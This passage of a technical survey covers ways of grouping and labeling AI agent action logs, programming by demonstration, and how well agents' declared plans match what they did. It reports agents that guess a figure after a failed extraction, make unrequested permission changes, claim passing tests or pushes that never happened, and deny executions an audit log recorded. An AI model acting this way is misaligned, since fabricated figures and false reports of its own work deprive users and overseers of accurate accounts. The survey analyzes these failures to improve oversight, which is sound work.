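A high consistency score is easy to get. Claude Sonnet 3.7 both wrote the labels and judged them, and its instructions were to accept any step whose events were an attempt to make progress toward the goal, even an unsuccessful one, and any step with no events. The label "read the second invoice's total" would pass for events 8–11 because the agent did try to read it. This rule is sensible for comparing how people and agents approach a task, but it makes the 95.6% weak evidence that the labels describe what the agents achieved. Neither score measures how well the boundaries match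 a reference grouping.

The researchers also partly reconstructed the logs of two of the four agents, ChatGPT Agent and Manus. They could see only the text and screenshots in the user interface, so they inferred the actions from what each agent wrote about its thinking. If an agent misdescribed an action, the log was wrong before any grouping began.

### Task Model Induction

Wang and colleagues' pipeline treats each recording as one continuous piece of work. By contrast, Task Model Induction, which Jiang and colleagues published in August 2026, separates interleaved tasks. It uses GPT-5.4 at every stage.

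The method places boundaries by having a language model read descriptions of the grounded events, first backward to find semantic actions and then forward to find activities. On the backward pass, the model reads that a number ended up in the sheet before it reaches the failed extraction in event 10, so it can interpret the extraction as part of filling that cell. Jiang and colleagues instruct the model to group a failed attempt with the operation it was meant to complete, provided the intent has not changed. The model has to determine whether typing a guess continues the intent to read the invoice.

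When the model reaches event 8 on the forward pass, the earlier events show that the first total is already in the sheet, so opening message B looks like the start of a new activity. The program processes long logs in batches, and a later pass rejoins activities that were split between batches.

Next, the program assigns each activity to a task. Every task has a profile with a short summary and a few identifiers, such as the names of files, projects or people. The program compares each new activity with the existing profiles, adds it to the closest task or starts a new one, and updates the profile. The identifiers let the program recognize a task when its name changes. In one recorded session, the website for a user study appeared first as a code repository and later under a web address with a different name.

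If the invoice agent were also publishing a price list, the two profiles might contain "budget, invoices, Dana" and "price list, customers". If an API call in event 12 named the budget, the program could match it to the right profile. If the call contained only a document number in neither profile, the program would have to rely on the summaries, which fit the price list better because that task requires a public sheet.

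After the last activity, another pass merges tasks with the same objective, since a long interruption can split one task into two. The program then builds two trees for each task. One contains the objectives, and the other describes the procedure as sequences and loops. The procedure tree has no "if" branches because a log records only the path the actor took.

For the invoices, the objective tree would probably have separate branches for the two totals, while the procedure tree would have a single loop of opening each message, downloading the file, extracting the text and typing the figure. The program combines them by keeping the loop and placing the objectives inside it. In the researchers' tests, the procedure tree corrected the boundaries of 64.5% of the nodes in the objective tree, and the objective tree corrected 21.9% of the nodes in the procedure tree. A loop makes the second invoice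 look like a repeat of the first, but Jiang and colleagues tell the model to record failures in the procedure, so a good result would mention that the second extraction failed.

### How well it separates tasks and describes steps

Jiang and colleagues tested the assignment of activities to tasks on 126 logs spliced together from separate recordings. For each log, they chose 2 to 15 tasks, took one recording of each, cut every recording into two, three or four pieces, and shuffled the pieces.

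| Pieces per recording | Adjusted Rand index | Average error in the number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.975 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.968 | 0.64 |
| All logs | 0.974 | 0.48 |

These scores are excellent and barely fall as switching increases. But the recordings were spliced together, so the model may be matching desktops, accounts and open files instead of tasks. Every piece also contained at least ten activities, so the test had no brief detours like a single permission change. The index compares activities, so it doesn't measure whether the boundaries between activities were right.

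The most common mistake, found in 6.8% of the labels the researchers checked, was treating part of a task, such as cleaning data before analyzing it, as a separate task. In about a third of these cases, the person had left the assigned work to do something personal, so the program's answer was arguably better than the reference.

A second test checked whether the step descriptions matched what happened in 38 human sessions. The main baseline was Wang and colleagues' toolkit, using GPT-5.4. Another baseline produced the entire task model from a single prompt.

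| Method | Accurate, according to GPT-5.5 | Accurate, according to Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Task Model Induction | 74.9% | 87.8% |
| Wang and colleagues' toolkit | 30.3% | 68.6% |
| Single prompt | 23.4% | 47.8% |

Task Model Induction leads the toolkit by 44.6 points with GPT-5.5 and by 19.2 with Claude Sonnet 5. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the whole procedure three times, the average accuracy was 69.1% according to GPT-5.5, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points across runs, and 90.1% according to Claude Sonnet 5.

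The toolkit had scored 92.8% for consistency on human sessions in Wang and colleagues' own check. The labels came from different models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but much of the difference probably comes from what each judge was asked. A judge that accepts any attempt toward a goal will approve many more labels than one that checks whether a description is faithful.

The toolkit produced an average of 106.7 steps per session, and GPT-5.5 rated only 18.4% of them as being at a sensible level of detail. Task Model Induction produced 19.5 objectives per session and the single prompt only 3.8, which supports dividing the work into stages. However, Jiang and colleagues wrote the scoring rules themselves, and rules about how goals relate to subgoals suit a tree better than a flat list.

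For coding agents, the judges checked only whether the tasks the program found included the agent's assigned task. The assigned task was among them in 93.24% of 74 runs according to GPT-5.5 and in 98.65% according to Claude Sonnet 5. All 74 runs were successful, so the test doesn't show how the method handles an agent that fails and hides the failure.

### WorkflowView: labels without boundaries

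Researchers can test labeling separately from division if every log contains one task. Verma and Counts (2026) did this in *Abstracting Cross-Domain Action Sequences into Interpretable Workflows* with WorkflowView, a framework they developed at Microsoft. They used 2,022 browser tasks, each with a written description, from 137 websites. The logs list the elements people clicked and the text they typed. GPT-4o described the actions in detail, then condensed its description into a short statement of the task.

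To compare this statement with the original description, Verma and Counts converted both into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and calculated their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The average score was 0.911 out of a possible 1. Two much smaller models scored 0.902 and 0.909, so this kind of labeling doesn't need a large model. These scores are hard to interpret on their own because many embedding models give fairly high scores to unrelated sentences. In a retrieval test, which is more informative, the right description was the closest match for 86% of the generated statements when all the descriptions were candidates, and for 92% when only those from the same website were.

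A label can pass both tests and still lose important details. One person had to create a list at Walgreens and add four personal care items. The generated label mentioned the list and the personal care items but not that there were four, although the log has a click on "Add to list" for each one. Another person searched for a hotel for three adults and one child from May 17 to May 20. The label listed three children and dates in April. The log recorded clicks on 17 and 20 but no month, so the model filled one in. A current model would probably count better than GPT-4o, but it couldn't recover a month that the log doesn't contain.

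The scoring method is a particular problem for checking agents because it treats the original task description as the best possible label. A program would score a perfect 1 on the invoice log by repeating the user's request, even though that label would leave out both the guess and the permission change.

The browser test didn't require the model to find boundaries, because each log held one task. WorkflowView was also used on logs from Microsoft Word, from which the researchers extracted up to 30 minutes of activity before and after each time a user accepted text from an AI tool. The model again had no boundaries to find, but it did have to discover categories of activity, such as reviewing comments. The researchers repeated the discovery step three times. The common categories, which covered over 90% of the sequences, reappeared with slightly different names. Rarer ones were less stable,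 and "document navigation" sometimes merged into a broader category. An unusual action by an agent would probably fall into a rare category.

Verma and Counts did not test whether describing the actions before condensing them works better than a single prompt. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that it would, although they tested a different set of stages.

### Granularity in the prompt

An instruction in the prompt often sets the level of detail in an automatic grouping. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to detect an agent's milestones with little computation, so that a stronger model could check the agent's work at those points. The training data came from 300 agent runs in which GPT-5.2 had marked the milestones. The researchers instructed GPT-5.2 to prefer higher-level signs of progress, avoid listing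 too many milestones and keep them at least three events apart.

In the invoice log, events 11 and 14 are natural milestones because the second figure is in the sheet by event 11 and the message to Dana has gone out by event 14. They are exactly three events apart, so the spacing rule would exclude a milestone for the permission change at event 12, however serious that change was.

Wei and colleagues had the model label each run five times. They counted an event as a milestone if at least three attempts marked it and as an ordinary event if none did, and they discarded events marked once or twice. Repeating the labeling reduces random errors, but it can't correct for the spacing rule, which applied to all five attempts. Discarding the ambiguous events also means the classifier never learns from the cases where its predictions would matter most.

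Jiang and colleagues' instructions encourage fine groups for semantic actions but coarser ones for activities and whole tasks. For semantic actions, they tell the model to split any range that contains several intentional operations. For activities, they tell it to keep supporting actions with the objective they make possible. Opening the sheet to anyone with the link arguably makes it possible for Dana to read it, so this rule favors the three-step grouping that hides event 12 inside "tell Dana". For whole tasks, they ask for "a small number of strong roots" and let the model absorb tiny one-off tasks into larger ones. This produces a readable summary of a working day, but an agent's unrequested detour is likely to be a tiny one-off task, so it could be absorbed too.

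In *HISR*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4o to divide agents' runs into segments so that training can reward progress on each subgoal, because they consider rewards for single actions too fine-grained. In their published examples, runs of seven or eight turns typically have five segments.

One of these examples shows how a label can make an action look more purposeful than it was. An agent in a simulated home had to wash clothes. It picked up the laundry basket and walked to the dining room, writing in its reasoning that this was possibly to find the washing machine. GPT-4o labeled the segment "moving toward the washing machine". The agent later put the basket on the machine, closed the door and switched it on. The labels for those segments are accurate, but a reader would have to notice that the agent never put clothes in the machine.

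The granularity of steps can change a study's conclusion. Wang and colleagues found that 74.6% of the top-level steps of people and agents matched. One level down, inside the matching steps, agents' steps matched 34.9% of the time with those of people who wrote programs for the work, but only 7.1% of the time with those of people who didn't. The top-level comparison alone would suggest that agents work much as people do, but the next level shows that they work more like programmers than like other people.

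## Splitting a demonstration into reusable steps

In programming by demonstration, software records a person performing a task once or a few times, then turns the recording into a program that repeats the task or adapts it to new cases. Unlike labels on a log, which only have to make sense to a reader, the steps in such a program also have to run on a computer.

### What reuse requires

Replaying a recording exactly rarely works for long. Cypher (1991), in *Eager*, gives the example of someone who selects "William" in "Dear William" and then "Mrs. Julie Kincaid" in "Dear Mrs. Julie Kincaid". An ordinary macro recorder can't select "Ms. Atkins" in the next letter, because it can't infer that the rule is to select everything after "Dear".

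"Enter the first total" is an adequate label for someone reading events 1–7 of the invoice log. To do the same work on another invoice, a computer would need four more things:

- Named inputs: 1200 is the total of one invoice, so the step needs a placeholder for whatever the next total is.
- A start condition: the message must have a file attached, and the sheet must be available.
- A checkable result: some test has to establish that the right number reached the right cell.
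- A loop: the step has to run once for each invoice and then stop.

In *CUA-Master*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a format that covers everything on this list except the loop. They extract reusable steps from instructional videos and recombine them into practice tasks for agents. Each step has its application, the ability it exercises, its preconditions, the environment it needs and a verifier that checks the result. The researchers remove details of the original task so that the step can run on different files. They merge steps with the same meaning but keep variants with different preconditions or verifiers. Someone skimming a log would seldom need that distinction.

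### Eager: detecting a repetition

Eager ran in HyperCard, Apple's program for building stacks of linked cards, and looked for loops while people worked. After each event, it searched the history for a similar one, with the same type of command and an object that fit a regular pattern, such as button 6 and then button 7. It treated the later event as the start of a new round and the events from the earlier one up to that point as the previous round. If the events that followed also matched those in the previous round, it had found a loop. Matches could be approximate, so Eager recognized 50, 72, 91 as the sequence 20i + 30, give or take 2.

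Eager highlighted its prediction of the user's next choice in green. Users could keep working by hand until the highlights were reliably right, then click an icon to have Eager finish the job. Cypher gave seven people three repetitive tasks each without telling them about Eager. They performed 17 of the 21 tasks correctly, and Eager detected the pattern in all 17, even when someone changed methods partway through. But everyone was uncomfortable when Eager took over, so Cypher added backup copies and a mode that paused before each action.

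Highlighting the next item doesn't show when the loop will end. Someone who wants to delete every document in a folder would see the same highlights if the program were about to delete every document on the disk. Eager therefore stopped at the end of the first structure it was processing, such as a stack of cards. It couldn't handle conditions or nested loops. The revised version waited for two complete rounds before offering help, so it couldn't have helped someone with only two invoices.

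### SMARTedit: keeping every consistent program

Users of SMARTedit, a text editor that learns repetitive edits, press a button to start and stop recording a demonstration. Working out what each action meant is harder. Lau, Wolfman and colleagues solve this problem in *Learning Repetitive Text-editing Procedures with SMARTedit* by keeping every program consistent with the examples so far.

Suppose a user wants to delete all the comments from a web page's code. The user moves the cursor 19 characters forward, to just before the first comment, and deletes it. The move could mean "go to column 19", "go forward 19 characters", "go to just after the word *sample*" or "go to just before the marker that opens a comment". SMARTedit keeps all of these interpretations. At the second comment, the column and the preceding word are different, so only the interpretations based on the comment marker remain.

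To choose an action, SMARTedit runs all the remaining programs and adds up the probabilities of those that produce the same result:

P(result) = Σ P(program), summed over the programs that produce that result

If the first invoice total went into cell B2, for instance, the next one might go one cell down (say, probability 0.5), in the first empty cell of the column (0.3) or in B2 again (0.2). The first two rules both lead to B3, so B3 has a total probability of 0.8.

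After one demonstration of deleting a comment, SMARTedit chose the right cursor position with 40% confidence and the right deletion with 27%. After the second, its confidence in the cursor position was 100%, which means only that all the remaining rules gave the same position there. One of those rules was to stop at the first character of the comment marker, which also begins every ordinary tag, so the rules would give different positions if a tag came before the next comment. In tests on tasks such as reformatting addresses, SMARTedit needed one to three demonstrations.

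### CoScripter: readable script lines

A user who can read a program has a better chance of catching its mistakes. *CoScripter* (Leshed, Haber and colleagues) describes a browser add-on that records web tasks as lines of near-English, such as "click the Search button", and can replay them. *The social scripting continuum* (Udell, 2007) reproduces a script for updating a Facebook status. One line originally had the program click a "Password" button instead of "Login", an error anyone could find by reading it.

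CoScripter has a simple form of named input. If the user types a value that is in their personal database, such as their phone number, CoScripter records the value's name in the script and fills in each later user's own value. It pauses at any line containing the word "you", such as "enter your password", until the user has done that part.

CoScripter had no reliable way to check whether a line of a script had worked. If a script said to click the "Health" link and the page had no such link, CoScripter clicked a random one. By the time of the study, 601 people at a large company had tried it, and 54 were active users. People who had stopped using it most often complained that it was unreliable, and some wanted parameters, loops and branches. One manager spent two to three hours getting scripts to work for 7,000 employees, which gives some idea of the work needed to turn a recording that works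 for its author into a step that works for others.

### Rousillon: nested loops from one row

Rousillon, a 2018 tool for collecting data from web pages, needs the user to demonstrate only the first row. Suppose someone wants every paper by every author on a list. They copy the first author's name, open that author's page and copy the first paper's title. Because the name and the title each belong to a list, the tool can write a loop over the authors that contains a loop over each author's papers. Helena, the browser extension and language behind Rousillon, can collect hundreds or thousands of rows this way. According to the dissertation *Democratizing Web Automation*, people who couldn't code wrote working Helena programs in 10 minutes, while programmers using other means ran out of time after an hour.

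Rousillon can only write programs that read data without changing anything, as *Programming-by-Demonstration for Long-Horizon Robot Tasks* (2023) points out. A wrong loop therefore produces a bad table but does no other damage. The same mistake when entering invoices would do more harm because it would change a shared budget. *WebRobot* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) covers a broader class of web tasks, in which a program moves information between a data source and a browser.

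Even when a program only reads data, it can be hard to tell what it has inferred, and users struggle to verify the results. Krosnick and Oney built ScrapeViz to address this problem. It shows the sequence of pages a program will visit and the source of each piece of data.

### Hierarchical and flat demonstrations

Language models can follow a demonstration without first turning it into a program. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (Xing, Lin and Lieberman, June 2026) tested whether dividing the demonstration into named steps helps them do so.

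Fixed rules divide the recording. A new group begins when the user clicks on a different part of the interface, when the page changes, or when the type of action changes, for example from navigating to entering data. Consecutive keystrokes that make up one operation stay together. One demonstration, which makes a title bold and sets it to 36 points, has seven actions in three groups:

| Group | Actions |
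|---|---|
| Select the title | Click the title box, press Ctrl+A |
| Make it bold | Press Ctrl+B |
| Set the font size | Click the size menu, press Ctrl+A, type 36, press Enter |

These rules would probably put event 12 of the invoice log in its own group, because changing a permission is a different type of action from typing a figure. Several of the prompts that ask a language model to group events by purpose give a worse result here.

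The agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, had to complete 85 tasks in Google Slides by writing a plan of API calls. The instructions were vague for 43 tasks, such as "make this slide look more professional", and precise for the other 42. The agent tried each task three times in each format and passed if it succeeded at least twice.

| What the agent received | Vague tasks passed, of 43 |
|---|---|
| Instruction only | 33 (76.7%) |
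| Flat list of actions | 37 (86.0%) |
| Flat list with a type for each action | 37 (86.0%) |
| Named groups | 39 (90.7%) |
| Named groups with start conditions, results and named inputs | 39 (90.7%) |

The improvement from no demonstration to named groups is statistically significant (p = 0.031), since six tasks changed from fail to pass and none changed the other way. But the agent also passed all six with the flat list. With named groups, it passed only two more tasks than with the flat list and failed none that the flat list passed, which gives a p-value of 0.5 by the same test.

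The agent had passed both of those tasks every time without a demonstration. In one, which required making a title and subtitle consistent, the flat list mixed actions on the title with actions on the subtitle, and the agent failed all three attempts. With named groups, it succeeded twice. The study is therefore better evidence that grouping can keep a confusing demonstration from doing harm than that it teaches an agent anything new. Xing and colleagues also suggest that groups help agents reproduce sequences of keystrokes, but in their main example, adding contact information to a slide, the agent passed all three attempts with the flat list.

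On the precise tasks, pass rates were between 85.7% and 88.1% in every format, so demonstrations gave no overall benefit when the instruction already specified what to do.

Start conditions and named inputs may still be necessary for reuse. Each demonstration showed the same task that the agent then had to perform, so marking "36" as a value that could change added very little. In two of the precise tasks, the demonstration contained coordinates or colors that didn't match the target. The agent passed both tasks every time without a demonstration and failed every time with one, whatever the format. This included the format with named inputs, so marking a value as changeable may not stop a model from copying it.

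### Skills from a single demonstration

A better test of reuse is whether steps from one task help with a different one. Jiang and colleagues tested this on a benchmark with 20 families of similar tasks. For each family, Task Model Induction built a tree from one successful run. A tool in OpenAI's Codex turned the tree into a skill, and an agent used the skill on other tasks in the family. For comparison, the researchers gave the same tool the raw demonstration and a summary by Wang and colleagues' toolkit.

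Jiang and colleagues report that the agent completed 18.57% of tasks with the trees and 14.29% with the best alternative, a relative improvement of 30%. These percentages match 13 and 10 successes in 70 attempts, so the difference may be only three tasks, which could easily be chance. The agent failed more than four-fifths of the tasks either way. OpenAI's small GPT-5-mini model both wrote the skills and carried out the tasks, and a stronger model might do much better with or without the skills.

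The trees can contain loops but not conditions, so a skill made from a successful run has no instructions for handling failures unless the tool that writes the skill adds them.

### Subgoal memory

Another option is to store individual steps and let an agent look them up when it needs them. Luo, Beechey and colleagues (2026), in *Subgoal-aware Memory Graph for GUI Agent*, did this for agents that operate phones. A language model divides past runs into subgoals, each a series of consecutive actions with one intent. For each subgoal, the memory keeps:

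- the screenshots from its start and end
- a description of the intent
- a description of what changed between the two screenshots
- a summary of what the agent did
- a judgment by a language model of whether it succeeded ("yes", "no" or "uncertain")

The program discards the screenshots in between. It then merges screens into one node of a graph if the cosine similarity of their image embeddings is at least 0.9. Each subgoal becomes an arrow from its start screen to its end screen. When the agent reaches a familiar screen, it receives the subgoals that began there, including the failed ones, so it can avoid repeating a mistake.

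The researchers tested the memory with a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 13 difficult phone tasks.

| Memory | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 34.19% |
| Subgoals in a flat list | 30.77% |
| Single actions in a graph | 38.46% |
| Whole tasks in a graph | 36.75% |
| Subgoals in a graph | 45.30% |

The flat list also contained subgoals but did worse than no memory, so much of the gain seems to come from retrieving steps by screen. The percentages are consistent with 40 successes in 117 attempts without memory and 53 with the full system. With only 13 tasks, easy gains on a few of them could account for the difference. Luo and colleagues also don't report whether the stored runs came from the same 13 tasks. If they did, the test would be much easier.

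This memory could lose the most important part of the invoice log. To save space, the program discards a subgoal if an earlier one has the same start screen, end screen, success label and intent, without comparing the actions in between. Suppose the agent began both invoices from the list of search results and ended both in the sheet. If the judge accepted the second entry as a success, the program would treat events 8–11 as a duplicate of events 3–7 and delete them, including the failed extraction and the guess. The permission change in event 12 might not alter the screen, in which case its arrow would lead from a node back to itself.

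### Log2Plan: blocks from user logs

*Log2Plan* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) builds its library from about 20 hours of recorded ordinary computer use instead of deliberate demonstrations. Fixed rules convert the raw events into 19 kinds of higher-level event, such as "Switch Focus" and "Text Input". GPT-4o then groups these into tasks, gives each task a title and a one-sentence description, and labels the application and type of action. Unlike the programs that find office routines, Log2Plan doesn't require many repetitions of the same work.

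When the user gives a command, the system retrieves nine groups of tasks with similar labels, and a planner uses them to write a list of actions. A second planner matches each action to a block with empty slots and fills the slots using what is on the screen. The block for renaming a file has four parts: click an object, press F2, type a name and press Enter. To rename a paper about attention to "Transformer", the planner fills in the paper's file as the object and "Transformer" as the name. It also judges whether the action is possible on the current screen, which serves as a start condition. A flag on each action marks whether the system should hand it to the user, for example to enter a password.

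Log2Plan completed 80.0% of 200 tasks, compared with 28.0% without the mined logs. The paper's text gives 80.0% and an average time of 61.7 seconds, but a table swaps the two numbers. Even 61.7% would be more than double the score without logs. Many of the test websites didn't appear in the logs, so the gain can't all come from replaying recorded work. In one case, the system combined separate records to write a meeting note in Word, schedule the meeting in Outlook and attach the note, a sequence that nobody had recorded.

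Lee and colleagues acknowledge that redundant and unimportant tasks build up in the library and make retrieval worse. Logs can also record work that was done badly. If the invoice log went into the library, a later request to update the budget could retrieve the permission change as part of the user's normal process.

### "Enter one invoice" as a reusable step

Events 3–7 are the best starting point for a reusable step in the invoice log because the extraction worked and the figure had a source. A usable version might look like this:

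| Part | "Enter one invoice" |
|---|---|
| Inputs | A message, a sheet and a cell |
| Start condition | The message has one file attached, and the cell is empty |
| Actions | Open the message, download its file, extract the text, open the sheet if it is closed, type the total in the cell |
| Check | The number in the cell equals the total in the extracted text |
| Loop | Once for each invoice that the search in events 1 and 2 found |

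Only the actions come more or less directly from the recording. The agent typed 1200, but a person or program has to infer that this was the invoice's total and not, for example, the amount before tax. The recording also doesn't show whether the next figure belongs one row down or in the row with the supplier's name. SMARTedit would keep both rules until another example eliminated one. The agent had to open the sheet only the first time, so that step needs either a condition or a place outside the loop.

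The second invoice breaks the step at event 10. The extraction produces no text, so there is no total to type and event 11 has no input. The check in the table would stop the program there. The program could then ask the user to read the invoice and type the total, as CoScripter does with a "you" line. A looser check, such as whether the cell contains a number, would accept 950.

The failure does more damage if the program learns from both invoices. "Type the total from the extracted text" accounts for 1200 but not 950, because event 10 produced no text. A program that kept only the rules consistent with every example would discard this correct rule. A program that allowed conditions could fit both entries with the rule "if the extraction fails, type a plausible number". That rule accurately describes what the agent did, but running it on a hundred invoices would put an invented figure in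 the budget for every unreadable file. To avoid this, someone would have to mark events 8–11 as a failure before the program learned from them.

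## Plans declared by the agent and groups inferred from outside

A program that groups a log from outside has to infer what the agent was trying to do. The agent could state this itself, and many agents already write down their steps before or during the work. Using those statements as the groups would make the inference unnecessary, provided the statements were accurate.

### Where the steps come from

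| Source | When it appears | How an event gets its step |
|---|---|---|
| Plan stated beforehand | Before the first event | Software tracks the current step and files events under it |
| Running to-do list | During the run | An event falls between two changes to the list |
| Description of each action | Alongside the event | The agent writes the description with the action |
| Inferred grouping | Usually after the run | A separate program reads the log and decides |

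Suppose the invoice agent had begun by declaring four steps: find the invoices, enter the first total, enter the second total, and tell Dana.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that works from a plan of this kind. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, writes the plan, which the user can edit and must accept before work starts. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent that will carry it out. During the run, the Orchestrator keeps the number of the current step. Each round, it records in a "progress ledger" whether the plan needs to change and whether the current step is complete. It proposes a new plan to the user if the plan needs to change, and adds one to the step number if the step is complete.

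The interface shows each step as a collapsible banner with its actions inside, and closes the banner when the step ends. Where an action appears therefore depends on when the Orchestrator marks a step complete. If it marked the third step complete after event 11, the permission change in event 12 would appear under "tell Dana", but if it did so after event 12, the change would appear under "enter the second total". The interface has no banner for actions that serve neither step.

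Coding agents often keep a to-do list instead. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, an item starts as pending, becomes "in progress" when the agent begins it, and ends as completed or deleted. Each change is a tool call in the log, so a program can assign the events between an item's start and end to that item, although this is ambiguous if two items are in progress at once. According to Anthropic's earlier documentation, an older tool had the agent replace the whole list at every change, so a program had to compare successive lists to notice that an item had been removed.

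This source of declared plans may be disappearing. By default, Claude Code now provides the list tools only on Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. Newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written list, and developers who want one have to turn the tools on.

Descriptions of single actions correspond most closely to events. Magentic-UI writes one for each action and shows a summary of the group when the user collapses a step. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) explains this design and reports user experiments with the system.

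An agent may state plans that don't match each other. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. In the 535 sessions with both a to-do list and a prose plan, the two matched with an average F1 of only 0.275. The lists typically followed the user's request, while the prose plans came later, after the agent had read some code, and covered the next few changes. Grouping a log by the agent's own plan therefore still requires choosing a granularity.

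### The case for using the agent's own steps

The argument for relying on declared steps goes like this:

1. The agent knows what it is trying to do.
2. It states this truthfully.
3. It files each event under the step that the event serves.
4. So its declared steps are the right groups, with the right labels.

The argument for using the agent's declared plan has some merit. The agent has the user's request and the whole conversation, which a program reading only the events lacks. A declared plan also sets the size of the steps in advance, and in Magentic-UI the user has already approved it. A user who approved a four-step plan will probably find four banners, one per step, easier to follow than groups that an outside program chose.

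### Plans change during the run

An agent may know its goal when it writes the plan and later pursue a different one. After event 10, the invoice agent gave up on reading the second total and typed a guess, a step its plan doesn't include.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how far agents departed from their plans in 2,646 sessions:

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

P is the sequence of planned steps, |P| is its length and L is the log. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the largest number of planned steps that appear in the log in the planned order. The average divergence was 0.357, and agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. Both figures are rough because the researchers first reduced every planned step and every action to one of six types, such as reading, writing or running a command, so a plan to edit one file would count as carried out if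 the agent edited another.

The formula also ignores anything the agent added. The invoice run would have a divergence of 0 because all four declared steps happened in order, even though the agent also made the guess and the permission change.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), Oota, Herrera and colleagues used a stricter test. Their program matches each declared step to recorded actions by fixed rules. A run passes only if the program finds every step in the declared order, though the run may include other actions in between. On three sets of tasks, involving a simulated home, websites and software repair, between 12.1% and 44.6% of runs passed, depending on the model. The abstract gives 22–45%, which leaves out the lowest result. On a fourth set, also involving websites, the range was 42.2% to 67.9%.

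Longer plans passed less often. With DeepSeek-V4 on one set of web tasks, 73.3% of the shortest plans passed, compared with 5.9% of those with more than ten steps. Some decline is inevitable when a single missing step fails the whole run. If each step had a 90% chance of a match, a three-step plan would pass 73% of the time and an eleven-step plan 31%. The actual drop was much steeper, although few plans had more than ten steps. *From Plan to Action* (2026), another study of programming agents, also found that they varied in how closely they followed a plan they had been given.

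Software can reduce drift by holding the agent to the type of plan it declared. When Oota and colleagues replaced a general-purpose agent loop with programs that did this, the success rate rose from 48% to 92% in the simulated home and from 36% to 44% on software repair. Some of these programs also revise the plan or try several candidates, so following the plan more closely may not explain the whole gain.

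Departing from a plan is often harmless. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found no relation between departing from the plan and whether the developer later changed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). An agent that finds a better route should take it, but the steps of the old plan are then poor labels for what it did.

### Accounts can be false

Agents sometimes report actions they never took. In one of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, an agent reported "All tests pass", but its commands had only searched the test files for text. In another, an agent reported that it had pushed its changes to a remote server, but the log contains no push command.

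A report can also be false when every action in it happened. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the findings. The page still requested 100, so the change had no effect there. The edit would pass as a completed step, and only checking the page would reveal the problem. Overstated success made up 69.3% of the study's unfaithful claims, but this figure doesn't measure how often agents make false claims.

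False denials matter more for security. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in workspaces containing a file that can run in place of a legitimate software module. In one trial, an agent claimed the file had never run, but an independent audit log had recorded 19 executions.

The descriptions an agent writes during a run can be wrong too. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' sessions, Magentic-UI's text log listed three items added to a shopping cart that held only two. The descriptions can also be incomplete, because a model can solve a problem without writing down all of its reasoning.

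Rates of false reporting depend heavily on the denominator. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026) examines what goes wrong when people delegate work, using 163,487 Reddit posts from eight communities interested in AI. A language model identified 4,367 posts (2.7%) that described an agent departing from what its user expected. These posts contained 6,623 separate failures in 23 categories. Of these failures, 679 (10.3%) were misreported actions and 763 (11.5%) were departures from the expected or approved plan.

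The 10.3% is therefore a share of reported failures. Nobody knows how many successful runs the posters left out, so the figure doesn't show how often agents misreport their actions across all runs. The model also missed some failures, a tradeoff for higher precision. On a sample that people had checked, its average recall was 0.66 and its precision was 0.95.

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users. Each rated five categories, so each category had only 14 to 17 raters. How often a category appeared on Reddit was almost uncorrelated with how many of its raters had experienced it (rank correlation 0.031). Across the categories, participants expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, and they considered misreported actions both serious and hard to notice. The survey did not measure whether people actually noticed the failures.

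*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a finding that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes in 20,574 coding sessions. The percentage is a share of episodes, not sessions.

The other comes from *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026), which gave 16 models office-style tasks in a simulated set of applications. Some runs added hazards, such as a message from someone else asking the agent to change the task, or an error that left it unclear whether a payment had gone through. A program compared the agents' messages with the call log and the final state of the databases. In 27.4% of runs without hazards and 61.4% of runs with all of them, agents reported success on an unfinished task or claimed an action they had never taken.

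The failure rate also rose, from 30.5% to 68.7%, so the hazards may not have made the agents less honest. If nearly all the overclaiming happened in failed runs, agents overclaimed in about nine out of ten failures in both conditions. That would still be a problem for declared steps, because a "completed" mark would be least reliable in the runs that most need checking.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether final reports lean toward the original plan when the agent has abandoned it. With R as the sequence of actions that the report implies, they calculated:

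repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

A positive value means the report resembles the plan more than the log. The median across 2,327 sessions was 0, but repair rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.548). The paper concludes that reports drift toward the plan when the work departs from it.

The formulas themselves produce some of that correlation. If every planned step appears in the log in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan must also appear in the log, so repair cannot be above 0. In general, repair cannot exceed divergence × |P| / |R|. The drift may be real, but the correlation is weaker evidence for it than it appears. If the drift is real, the plan and the report could agree while neither matches the log, so their agreement would be poor evidence that the agent did the work.

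### Events outside every step

Even a truthful agent that followed its plan could do something the plan didn't mention. The permission change fits none of the four declared steps, so software that assigns every event to a declared step would put it in the wrong one. Such additions are a common complaint, and work outside the requested task accounted for 498 of the 6,623 failures (7.5%) reported by Mittal and colleagues.

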